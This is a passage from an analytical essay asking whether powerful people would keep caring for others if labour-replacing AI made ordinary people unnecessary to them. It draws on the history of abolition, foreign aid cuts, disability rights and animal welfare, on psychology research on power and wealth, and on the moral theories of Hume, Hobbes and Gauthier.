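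If Drescher is right, national profit can't explain the campaign against slavery, and many people in Britain, most of them not in power, must have cared enough to pay for ending it.

### Churches and voters

By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone acted on it. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* discusses many people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and then did nothing. Those who eventually acted were mostly Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. They believed that God would punish England for its sins, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as a single corrupt power that also oppressed them. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that they cared more about reforming England than about Africans, whose cultures they neither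 knew nor respected.

A believer who opposes slavery to save England from God's anger thinks the slaves matter, or he wouldn't expect God to be angry. But his concern looks partly instrumental because he expects something in return. The 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned Parliament in 1789 had a simpler motive. They wanted the slave trade ended because it was inhuman, even though they expected to lose sales in Africa.

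When Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, few Dissenters could vote and only about thirty members of the Commons were firm abolitionists. But petitions in 1791–92 had gathered about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men. Kaufmann and Pape argue that conservatives gave way because a repressive wartime government needed to look responsive, and the ban threatened them less than widening the vote would have. The planters and merchants who stood to lose had perhaps 20 to 36 votes in the Commons. American slaveholders had far more wealth and power, and it took a war to defeat them.

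After the reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 6% of adults but 21% of the electorate, a share larger than the usual gap between the two main parties. A government that dropped the campaign risked losing office. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral cause they don't share because they need the support of people who do.

Voters' commitment had limits. In 1841 the government fell after proposing to let in foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, on equal terms. By 1846 demand for cheap sugar was stronger, and Parliament equalised the duties. Production in Cuba and Brazil boomed, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the all-time peak.

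Enslaved people had some leverage, since a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and the planters' brutal response helped turn British opinion against slavery. But they depended mainly on allies whose support British politicians needed.

### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is the closest modern equivalent, although it costs much less. Aid from rich countries averaged 0.33% of their national income between 1975 and 1996 and was 0.34% in 2024. In 2025, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

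Much foreign aid serves the donors' interests. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that colonial history and political alliances affected where aid went as much as the recipients' needs and policies did. The Nordic countries were an exception and favoured the poorest. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) used the rotating seats on the UN Security Council as a cleaner test, because a poor country that takes a seat for two years becomes more useful to the United States without becoming any poorer. They found that American aid to these countries rose by 59% on average while they held a seat and fell back when they left.

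The end of the Cold War removed a large strategic reason for Western aid, because donors no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. Their aid fell from 0.33% of national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, partly because of budget deficits. Donors were still giving about two thirds of the earlier share, and they reversed much of the cut over the following decade. Some of the aid that continued probably served other interests, such as trade, so two thirds is too high an estimate of the share that donors gave out of concern for the recipients.

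Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the main donors and the European Union's institutions in 2025, while the countries that the UN classes as least developed received $28.1 billion in total, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Nearly half of Ukraine's money was loans under a scheme that uses income from frozen Russian assets, so the comparison exaggerates what donors gave up for Ukraine. Even so, Ukraine matters to Europe's security in a way that Malawi, one of the least developed countries, doesn't.

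### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to 0.26% of donors' income. This was the largest annual fall on record, and the United States accounted for three quarters of it. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had been the world's largest humanitarian donor. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid. The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

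Nobody knows how many people have died as a result. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, estimated the deaths by assuming that one life is lost for every $3,457 cut from American health aid and every $17,837 cut from humanitarian and food aid. The fall in actual spending would mean between 500,000 and a million deaths in a year, and the fall in new commitments, which affect later spending, would mean between 670,000 and 1.6 million. The ranges are wide because the size of the cut depends on the year used for comparison. American health spending in 2025 was $0.8 billion below its 2023 level but $3.1 billion below its 2024 level. The method also assumes that officials cut the best programmes as readily as the worst, although they spared some life-saving work, and it ignores anything other governments did to fill the gap.

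Forecasts over longer periods are much higher. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet* in 2025, links the agency's funding to about 92 million fewer deaths between 2001 and 2021 and projects roughly 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if its work almost entirely stops. A later forecast, reported in *Financing the transition*, covers all donors and assumes milder cuts. It projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 6.2 to 12.6 million. Under severe cuts, it projects 22.6 million, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. Both forecasts rely on statistical links between aid and death rates, so some of the improvements they attribute to aid may have had other causes.

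Clinic records cover less but involve less guesswork. UCSF's *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (2026) reports that clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania enrolled 59% fewer new patients in the first five weeks after the money stopped than in the same period of 2024. The clinics kept treating people partly because many staff worked without pay. The Center for Global Development reports that the number of people on HIV treatment with support from PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, fell by 3.7 million across 31 countries. About 2.9 million of them were in South Africa, where many probably stayed on their drugs because the government had promised money to continue treatment.

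Associated Press reporters have documented deaths in several countries, including children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia who died after cuts to food and nutrition programmes, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). The US government insists that nobody has died because of USAID's closure.

The recipients were about as useful to the United States in 2025 as in 2024, and foreign assistance took only about 1% of the federal budget. The American cuts therefore seem to have happened because people who valued the aid less took over the decisions. President Trump and other critics called the agency wasteful and badly run, so some of them may have doubted that it did much good. But the new strategy puts more weight on what the United States gets back, such as access to a country's health data. Britain's government, by contrast, cut aid to pay for more defence, which is closer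 to a rise in the cost of helping.

The people who lost food or medicine had no vote in the countries that made the cuts. They also had no allies like the Dissenters, who had enough votes to bring down a government and were willing to do it over this one issue.

### Disabled people

Severely disabled people are a closer comparison to workers whom AI might replace, because they live in the same country as the people who decide how to treat them, and some will never do paid work.

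Legal protection for disabled people has grown a great deal. In 1970 American schools taught only about one disabled child in five. A federal law of 1975 promised all of them a free public education. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that a school district in New Hampshire had to teach a profoundly disabled boy even without proof that he would benefit. Schools could not have expected him to repay the cost in taxes. More than 190 countries and organisations have joined the UN's 2006 convention on the rights of disabled people.

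Parents won much of this in the courts, and disabled people campaigned for themselves. In 1977 protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks to make the government issue rules against discrimination. Disability also affects powerful families. Senator Tom Harkin, a sponsor of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, had a deaf brother and gave part of a speech on the bill in sign language. Supporters of the act also argued that it would move people off benefits and into jobs, an argument that would lose its force if there were few jobs. But anyone can become disabled, so even a selfish voter has a reason to want good care for disabled people, and AI would not remove that reason.

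In Nazi Germany, officials treated disabled people as a cost. School arithmetic books included problems on what asylums cost the state, and a propaganda poster put the cost of one patient's lifetime care at 60,000 Reichsmarks. In 1940 and 1941, staff of a programme now known as T4 gassed about 70,000 patients. Doctors chose the victims from forms that recorded what work each patient did, and patients who could do useful work were much more likely to survive. Officials calculated that the killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

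That was less than 90 million a year, when the government was spending tens of billions on war. Germany could easily have afforded to keep these people alive. But the regime also wanted hospital beds, and its leaders believed in purging the nation of hereditary illness. In terms of the earlier algebra, many of them therefore put a weight of zero or less on these patients' lives. Democracies shared some of these ideas. Under eugenic laws, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them disabled.

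Relatives and clergy protested the killings. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, preached that if the state could kill unproductive people, then injured workers, wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old were in danger. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassing to stop. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang the bishop, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared losing the support of Catholics in the region during the war.

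Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, because by then the programme had already killed roughly as many people as its planners intended. Despite the official halt, doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until 1945, and probably killed more people this way than staff had gassed. Galen appealed partly to his listeners' own interests, and he was safe mainly because the regime needed those listeners as workers and soldiers.

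### Animals

Animals cannot vote or petition, and philosophers disagree about what people owe to beings too weak to bargain. Yet in 1822, when very few British people could vote, a Parliament of landed gentlemen made it a crime to treat horses and cattle cruelly. William Wilberforce, who had led the fight in the Commons against the slave trade, helped found the society that prosecuted offenders. In 1835 Parliament banned bull-baiting, by then mostly a sport of the poor, but fox-hunting, which landowners enjoyed, remained legal in England until 2005.

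Some later reforms have cost people money. The European Union banned bare battery cages for hens from 2012. In 2018, 63% of voters in California backed a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, although it was likely to raise prices. One vote hardly changes the price of eggs, so each person can be kind at little expense by voting for such a law. Larger changes are much harder to win support for. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming.

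People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Most are chickens, bred to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Many people who eat them also spend thousands on a sick dog. Their concern for animals is real, but it does little for the animals they eat, which suffer because they are useful. Serfs and sharecroppers also suffered because they were useful, though they could sometimes leave.

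The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but machines replaced them, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. Owners bred fewer and sold many for slaughter, some for pet food. People now keep most horses for pleasure, and these probably have easier lives than cab horses did. Horses are an imperfect comparison for workers, because owners decided how many horses were born.

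### Allies with leverage

| People or animals helped | Who pushed for it | Cost | The helpers' leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved Africans | Dissenters and other churchgoers | About 1.8% of British national income a year | Petitions, then a fifth of the electorate |
| Recipients of aid | Charities, churches and diplomats | About 0.3% of donors' income | Weak, since aid decides few elections |
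| Disabled people | Disabled people, their families and some clergy | Large sums for schools and care | Votes and lawsuits, or a wartime regime's need for support |
| Farm animals | Welfare campaigners | Somewhat dearer food | Votes in referendums, but few people who put animals first |

The most expensive help went to people whose allies could threaten a government. If AI made it safe for rulers to ignore voters, petitioners and bishops, then enslaved or disabled people could lose this protection, even if as many people cared about them as before.

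Leverage helps the weak only if the people who hold it care about them. Most Dissenters had nothing material to gain from freeing slaves, and neither did the Sheffield cutlers. When power is widely shared, a committed minority can sometimes hold the balance of power and make everyone else bear the burden of its cause. If a few people controlled the machines, a minority like that would have nothing to bargain with, and help for the weak would depend on what those few cared about. The Parliament of 1822 had little to fear from voters and still protected horses and cattle, though its members gave up almost nothing by doing so.

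## What power and wealth do to concern for others

Powerful people might come to care less about others because they no longer need them, which would be the change of heart described earlier. Psychologists have run hundreds of studies on whether power and wealth reduce people's concern for others.

Magee and Smith's *The social distance theory of power* (2013) offers the theory closest to the question. It treats power as one-sided dependence, in which one person needs the other less than the other needs them, and holds that the less dependent person feels more distant. A manager with forty applicants for a job may forget most of their names by evening, while each applicant goes over everything the manager said. Magee and Smith predict that this distance affects how well powerful people judge what others are thinking, how they respond to it and what they feel. They also expect distance to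 make people think more abstractly, so a manager might think about staffing levels and forget that someone has rent to pay.

Labour-replacing AI would make dependence about as one-sided as it can be, so this theory predicts that its owners would come to feel very distant from everyone else. They would not necessarily become indifferent, because someone who has stopped noticing other people's troubles may still help when a journalist or a friend points them out. If abstract thinking makes people stick to their principles, as Magee and Smith also predict, a distant ruler with good principles might follow them more faithfully.

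In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), van Kleef and colleagues studied empathy in face-to-face conversations. Participants told each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. They could read their partner's emotions as well as anyone else, but they seemed less interested in forming a relationship. This fits the theory, since people who feel they need nobody new have less reason to get involved. But participants already had their sense of power before the study, so less compassionate people may come to feel powerful, rather than power making people less compassionate.

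### Handing out power in the laboratory

To find out whether power causes the difference, researchers have to assign it at random. Most ask some participants to remember or imagine having power over someone and others to remember or imagine lacking it. Some give participants roles, such as boss and subordinate. Researchers then measure *prosocial behaviour*, meaning acts that benefit others, such as giving, helping and cooperating.

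Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results of this kind from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. On average, power made people less prosocial by 0.08 standard deviations, less than half of what is usually called a "small" effect (about 0.2). The plausible range is −0.26 to 0.11, so the true average could be zero. Assigning people a role made no more difference than asking them to remember or imagine one.

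The effect varied widely between situations. When others could see what participants did, power made them more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, enough that the average person in the powerful group would help more than about 77% of the powerless group. When nobody could see, the estimate was −0.37, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Power also made people more generous when the appeal stressed what the giver would gain (0.72), but had no clear effect when the appeal stressed the good of others (−0.07). In experiments by Yao and colleagues that Zhu and colleagues describe, participants who felt powerful gave more than the powerless if donors' names would be public and less if the names would be secret.

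These results suggest that power makes people respond more to what they get out of helping. Helping can earn them a good reputation, so much of the generosity that others can see is instrumental. People who no longer needed the public's work or votes might still want its admiration, and would probably still want one another's. Whether this desire for admiration protected ordinary people would depend on whether the powerful admired those who helped ordinary people.

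The evidence on visibility is thin, with ten results for help that others could see and thirteen for help they couldn't. For five of the thirteen, the table of results also lists a negative estimate beside a range centred on a positive number. If the minus signs were wrong, the apparent loss of generosity in private would disappear. Zhu and colleagues describe two of these studies in ways that support the minus signs, so the ranges are probably misprints.

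Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), including Smith, the co-author of social distance theory, report contrary results in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*. They distinguish power, which is control over things other people want, from status, which is other people's respect. In experiments with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more money anonymously, while those who felt they had more status gave less.

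People with secure control don't depend on others' respect, so they can be kind even when it is unpopular. For example, a senator who needs no donors can defend a hated minority. If Hadar and colleagues are right, independence could free powerful people to act on whatever concern they have. But the finding about anonymous gifts is a single correlation in a small sample, and it doesn't outweigh the experiments that Zhu and colleagues pooled.

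Some of the older evidence that power reduces empathy has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2025 attempt to repeat a 2011 experiment on power and empathic concern. The new experiment had 265 participants and found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless conditions.

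### Does power amplify character?

The largest synthesis is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University. It combines 1,712 results from 432 manuscripts and 269,534 participants. According to the theory it tests, power directs people's attention to rewards and makes them act more freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The results support the theory and suggest that power changes behaviour mainly through emotion, by making people feel better and therefore act more boldly.

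*Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, links power to helping others and speaking up more, but also to aggression, rash decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine: "It enhances or ignites what would normally be there." If that's right, independence from ordinary people would make kind people kinder and callous people worse, so its effect on concern for others would depend greatly on who held power.

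To show that power amplifies character, researchers have to measure people's character first and then give some of them power. The pooled results aren't enough, because power could increase both help and aggression on average even if it affected everyone in the same way.

In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2024) pooled 261 results and found that people's sense of their own power explained their behaviour better than the power they actually had. Apart from its effect on how powerful they felt, actual power made people more cautious in some respects. A dictator who expects a coup may therefore behave quite differently from one who has stopped worrying about coups because robots guard him.

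### Leaders who could help themselves

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) measured the character of students at a Swiss business school before giving some of them real power over other people's money. In the longer of two experiments, the students first said which way of dividing some money a "responsible leader" should choose. Only 3% picked the selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues told everyone the result and appointed 168 of the students as leaders.

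The leaders then divided money between themselves and their followers in three stages of five rounds each. The followers had no say and no way to retaliate. Every leader began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders whom the researchers had picked at random got two more followers, and in the third stage these leaders also got a very selfish option. The payoffs, in points worth two cents each, were:

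| Leader's choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 |
| Selfish, with one follower | 150 | 10 |
| Selfish, with three followers | 150 | 50 |
| Very selfish, with three followers | 250 | 10 |

Leaders could also choose to give up 10 points so that their follower got as much as they did.

Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among them, 47% of those who kept one follower never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with only 19% of those with extra power. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. For the other leaders, it stayed at about 14%. Because chance decided who got the extra power, the gap can't be due to selfish people seeking power.

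In the shorter experiment, 162 leaders each made one decision. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of choosing selfishly, compared with 78% for leaders with three followers and four options.

It is less clear that power changed what the leaders cared about. A selfish leader with one follower took 60 points from that person. With three followers, the same choice took only 20 points from each, which may have felt less serious. Selfish choices rose most clearly in the third stage, when the leaders could make much more money. Bendahan and colleagues set the payoffs so that the followers lost 6 points in total for every 5 a leader gained, so a leader who weighed those losses against his gain had no new reason to be selfish. But suppose a leader would break the rule he had just endorsed only for more than 80 extra points. He would turn down 50 and accept 150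 without having changed. Bendahan and colleagues think power lowers the reluctance to break the rule, but their results fit either explanation.

The experiment also tests the caffeine comparison, because the students had filled in a personality questionnaire weeks earlier that measured honesty. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but extra power corrupted them as much as it did other leaders. If power amplified character, it should have corrupted them less. Other traits did change the effect of power, which was about twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by DeCelles and colleagues in which power led to more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity.

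The leaders who never received extra power may be the most informative about dependence. They were ordinary students with complete control over the pay of one follower, a stranger they did not need for anything. In each stage, about half of them made no selfish choices, which meant giving up a dollar a round, and the rest took the extra money at least once. Some of those who gave up the money may have cared about the follower, and others may have wanted to live up to the rule they had just endorsed.

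### Are rich people less kind?

Wealth also makes people less dependent on one another. A family that can pay for childcare, repairs and taxis needs few favours from neighbours. In 2010 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues argued that poorer people have to rely on others, and so are more attentive to them and treat them better. In four studies, poorer participants gave more to strangers and were more willing to help a partner who had turned up late. In 2012 Piff's team reported seven more studies, in which richer people were more likely to lie in negotiations and take things from others, and drivers of expensive cars broke traffic laws more often.

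These findings were widely covered in the press, but they rested on small samples. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, note that the four studies of 2010 had between 81 and 155 participants each. They also cite Gregory Francis's calculation that, even if the effects were real, the chance of all seven later studies succeeding was only about 2%, which suggests that unsuccessful studies or analyses went unreported. Two teams later tried to repeat the 2012 findings and failed.

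Korndörfer and colleagues analyzed surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, mostly with thousands of people each. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, to volunteer and to help others in everyday life. They were also more trusting and more trustworthy in a game with real strangers. Some results varied between countries and measures, but none showed the negative effect that Piff's work predicted.

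The common claim that the poor give away a larger share of their income than the rich often rests on figures that leave out people who give nothing. In one set of American figures from 2007, donor households with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3% of it, while those with about $158,000 gave 2.1%. But poor households are less likely to give at all. Suppose one poor household in ten gives 4% of its income and six rich households in ten give 2%. Poor donors then give twice the share that rich donors do, but the average across all households is 0.4% for the poor and 1.2% for the rich.

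Surveys have problems too, because people may exaggerate their good deeds and €20 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They put letters addressed to someone else into the mailboxes of 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with about €27,000, in a Dutch city. Anyone could see through the envelope that it held a card from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, along with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use. The household only had to drop the letter in a public mailbox to send it on.

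Rich households returned 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. The gap was nearly as large (86% against 48%) for the transfer cards, which were worthless to anyone but Joost. Nobody in these households knew that researchers were counting, and Joost could do nothing for them in return, so the returns are good evidence that most of the rich households cared at least a little about a stranger. But posting a letter takes about three minutes, so it shows little about whether someone would accept higher taxes to feed people who had lost their jobs.

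Andreoni and colleagues also sent other households a letter promising them €20 for posting an enclosed envelope. Among rich households, which hardly needed the money, 69% posted it, a smaller share than had sent Joost the transfer card, a present to a grandson, without being paid. Among poor households, 60% posted it, a somewhat larger share than had helped Joost.

The poor households' low return rate may have come more from stress than from selfishness. With each week after payday, they became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter, while the rich households showed no such decline. An earlier version of the study, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, concluded that the two groups had the same concern for others and the rich simply had more money. In the published version, a gap of 31 points remained for the transfer cards after the economists allowed for the time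 since payday. They don't know why, though education or social status could be part of the reason. If poverty does make people less kind, an economy in which machines made everything cheaply might make them kinder by removing some of their worries.

### What others can see

The broadest evidence on class comes from *Social class and prosociality* (2025), led by Junhui Wu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It pools 1,106 results from 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. If everyone were ranked by class and by helpfulness, about 52% of the higher-class half would be in the more helpful half, compared with 48% of the lower-class half.

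The correlation between social class and helping was again higher for help that others could observe (0.065) than for private help (0.016, too small to distinguish from zero). Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, adds that only a few of the studies tested this, and suggests that higher-class people may care more about what generosity does for their reputation. The correlation was also higher for reported behaviour (0.104) than for behaviour researchers observed directly (0.016), according to the *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*. Boasting doesn't fully explain this gap, because reports by teachers, colleagues and other third parties showed about as strong a link as people's reports about themselves. The setting may help explain it, since much of the observed behaviour took place in laboratories, where income made almost no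 difference.

Richer people seem to be about as kind as everyone else in private, and they give a little more in public, so the evidence does not support the idea that wealth generally makes people callous. But the "higher-class" people in these studies were mostly employees and professionals who still depended on bosses, clients and colleagues. Their position is very different from that of someone who owned the machines that did everyone's work.

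### The preferences of an elite

People likely to gain power may differ from the public before they gain it. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality* describes a study in which Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits compared 208 Yale Law School students with less elite groups. When the study appeared in 2015, all nine US Supreme Court justices had studied law at Yale or Harvard.

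The participants divided money between themselves and another person. In one round, giving up a dollar might bring the other person three dollars, and in another only 50 cents. Players who care most about equality give up more when giving is expensive, to stop the other person falling behind, while those who care most about efficiency give more when it is cheap, because that increases the total. The Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one, according to Boston University. Berkeley undergraduates did so by about three to two, and American adults split roughly evenly.

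The Yale students were also less fair-minded than the public, meaning they gave their own payoff more weight relative to the other person's. Students whose choices favoured equality were more likely to later take jobs at nonprofit organisations, according to the abstract reproduced in *The wealthy are different from you and me* (Bownds, 2015). Jakiela thinks the results help explain why Washington has done so little about rising inequality, and told the University of Maryland that the pattern holds regardless of party.

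These findings suggest how the students might respond if AI made it very cheap to help people. Someone who cares about efficiency has good reason to give when a small sacrifice does a lot of good, but may see little wrong with enormous inequality once everyone has enough to eat. The findings don't show that power changed the students, who had little of it yet.

### The same people before and after

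Lotteries let researchers study people whose wealth changes by chance. Powdthavee and Oswald, in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), compared British lottery winners' views before and after they won. Winners tended to switch their support to a right-wing party and became less egalitarian, and the larger the prize, the more their views shifted. Most of the prizes were far too small to let the winner stop working.

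*Pocketbook Politics* uses Swedish lotteries with much larger prizes. Big winners became more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. They were no more likely than comparable people to vote or run for office, and the study detected no significant change in their other political views.

This narrow shift looks more like self-interest than a general loss of concern. A woman who wins a million has a new reason to dislike inheritance tax, because her children would now pay it. In the earlier algebra, her cost *c* has risen, so she may oppose the tax while caring about others as much as before. If she cared less about others in general, her views on other questions would probably have shifted too, though the study could have missed a modest shift.

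The British result is harder to explain this way, because the winners became less egalitarian as well as changing parties. They may have started by wanting lower taxes and then found reasons to think inequality fair. People often come to believe what suits them, and they can keep believing it after it stops suiting them. That would be a real change in values that began with a change in what they stood to lose.

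### From minutes to decades

*Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. In 82% of them, the researchers created the sense of power themselves, and only about 17% measured power that people had or felt in their own lives. An undergraduate who spends ten minutes remembering a summer as a camp counsellor still knows that the session will end, that the experimenter is in charge and that she has rent to pay. She may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly, as Bendahan and colleagues warn.

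In most of the studies Feenstra and colleagues reviewed, the researchers also specified how much power the participant had, but not how much the other person had. Such studies can show how feeling powerful affects people in general. They are less useful for finding out what happens when someone stops needing a particular group, which is the change labour-replacing AI would bring.

The effects could grow over time. If a ruler's concern for ordinary people fell by 2% a year, it would drop by about half in 35 years, but an hour-long experiment couldn't detect the change. Over those years he would also choose his own company, and his staff would learn which news he didn't want to hear. This isolation is the kind of distance that Magee and Smith's theory describes, but a laboratory doesn't reproduce it.

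The effects could also shrink over time. People who have just received power may enjoy it more than people who have held it for twenty years and feel responsible for the results. A sense of obligation can last for generations after the need for it has gone. This seems to have happened with the Highland chief who ruined himself feeding his tenants, although nobody knows how many other landlords stopped feeling obliged to theirs.

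To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could track the private giving of company founders for many years before and after they sold their firms, or of heirs before and after they inherited large fortunes. Billionaires' donations are a poor substitute for this data, because their largest gifts are usually public and nobody measured how generous they were before they became rich.

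## What moral theories say is owed to people one does not need

The Highland chief who ruined himself feeding his tenants seems to have felt he owed it to them, although they could no longer do anything for him. Philosophers disagree about whether he was right. On some theories, people owe justice only to those who can help or harm them, while on others, what a person in trouble is owed does not depend on whether anyone needs them.

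In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing in justice. They would have no rights or property and would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

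Hume concluded this because he thought rules of justice, by which he meant mainly rules about property and promises, exist only for their usefulness. They are useful in particular conditions, which philosophers call the *circumstances of justice*. Goods have to be scarce, but not so scarce that people must steal to live. People have to be generous enough to cooperate but too selfish to share everything. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies a further condition, rough equality of power, which Hume had only implied in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*.

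Labour-replacing AI could end both the scarcity and the rough equality of power that Hume thought justice depends on. He expected justice to become unnecessary if there were plenty of everything, because nobody needs property rights over things that everyone can have for nothing. But goods that machines make in vast amounts are still scarce for anyone the machines' owner shuts out. On his account, those people would have no claim in justice to a share without some equality of power.

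Hume's creatures are weak but useful, since they obey our orders. *Hume on Resentment* points out that he describes their position in words that sound social, such as command and obedience, yet denies that they and we form a society. So for Hume, a claim to justice depends on the power to resist. On his view, an unemployed man who can riot has a claim that a slave who cannot resist lacks, however badly the master needs the slave. Automated soldiers would therefore do more than automated factories to put ordinary people in the position of Hume's creatures.

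In one of his real examples, Hume wrote that Europeans were so much stronger than the native peoples of the Americas that they were tempted to see those peoples as creatures of this kind, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In his account, humanity should protect those whom justice does not cover, but in this case it failed too.

In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's vulnerability objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2021) argues that Hume nevertheless took duties of humanity as seriously as duties of justice. Hume thought that a rich man "lies under a moral obligation" to share what he doesn't need with people in want. Zagorac accepts that Hume recognised such duties but finds them unreliable, because people mostly act for those close to them, even though they can sympathise with anyone, including a character in a play. On this account, people also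 readily assume that a suffering stranger has someone nearer to help. Both readings can be right, because Sugden describes what people owe and Zagorac describes what they are likely to do.

### Morality as a bargain

Thomas Hobbes thought people were roughly equal by nature because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. Everyone is therefore in danger and gains by agreeing to limits and setting up a sovereign to enforce them. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines justice as keeping valid covenants and holds that there is no injustice until some power can compel people to keep them.

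Hobbes writes in Part II of *Leviathan* that if there had been "any man of Power Irresistible", whom nobody could threaten, that man would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes was thinking of God. He expected human kings to look after their subjects because a king's wealth and strength come from theirs. Olson makes much the same argument.

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who asks why he should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answered that a known promise-breaker cannot count on allies and that nobody can survive by his own power alone, but a ruler guarded by machines might be able to survive without allies.

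David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most complete modern theory of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. Gauthier tries to show that even people who care nothing for one another have reason to accept moral limits. Two people can gain by working together, but each could gain more by cheating, so each expects the other to cheat and they never start. Someone whose character stops her from cheating honest partners can find partners, so developing that character is in her interest. Margaret Moore explains that the approach is attractive because self-interest is an unproblematic motive, which makes it easy to explain why people would follow moral rules that further their interests.

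In 2013 Gauthier revised his rule for dividing what cooperation produces. For each person, take the gain she actually gets from cooperating and divide it by the largest gain she could have got. The best terms make the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. Some invented figures show what happens to a worker under this rule:

| | Worker alone | Owner alone | Both together | Worker gets | Owner gets |
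|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| AI does most of the work | 10 | 1,000 | 1,014 | 12 | 1,002 |
| AI does all the work | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the two produce 40 more together than apart. Either could in principle take all 40, so the fairest terms give each 20. In the last row, they produce no more together than apart, so there is nothing to divide. The owner has become about eight times richer, but the worker has no claim on any of that wealth, because Gauthier's rule divides only what people add by cooperating.

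Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit does not protect those who have nothing to offer. He observed that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them. Among unequals, one side may do best by coercing the other, and "on our theory would have no reason to refrain". In a passage that Sugden quotes, he says that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Workers replaced by AI could still reason and keep promises, but nobody would gain from an agreement with them.

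### Gauthier's limits on the strong

Gauthier did not want the strong to start bargaining from whatever they had seized, so he added a rule, adapted from John Locke, that he called the proviso. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?*, it forbids making yourself better off through dealings that leave another person worse off than she could expect to be if you were not there. Slavery breaks this rule, since the slave would do better without the master, but failing to help someone does not.

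An owner of AI who laid off all his workers would therefore have done nothing wrong, but one who took over their farmland for data centres and left them hungry would owe them compensation. The proviso also requires that private ownership of land leave others no worse off than when everyone used the land in common. So a few people who owned everything would seem to owe everyone else at least as good a living as common land would have given them. This would prevent starvation, but it is a very low standard for a very rich economy.

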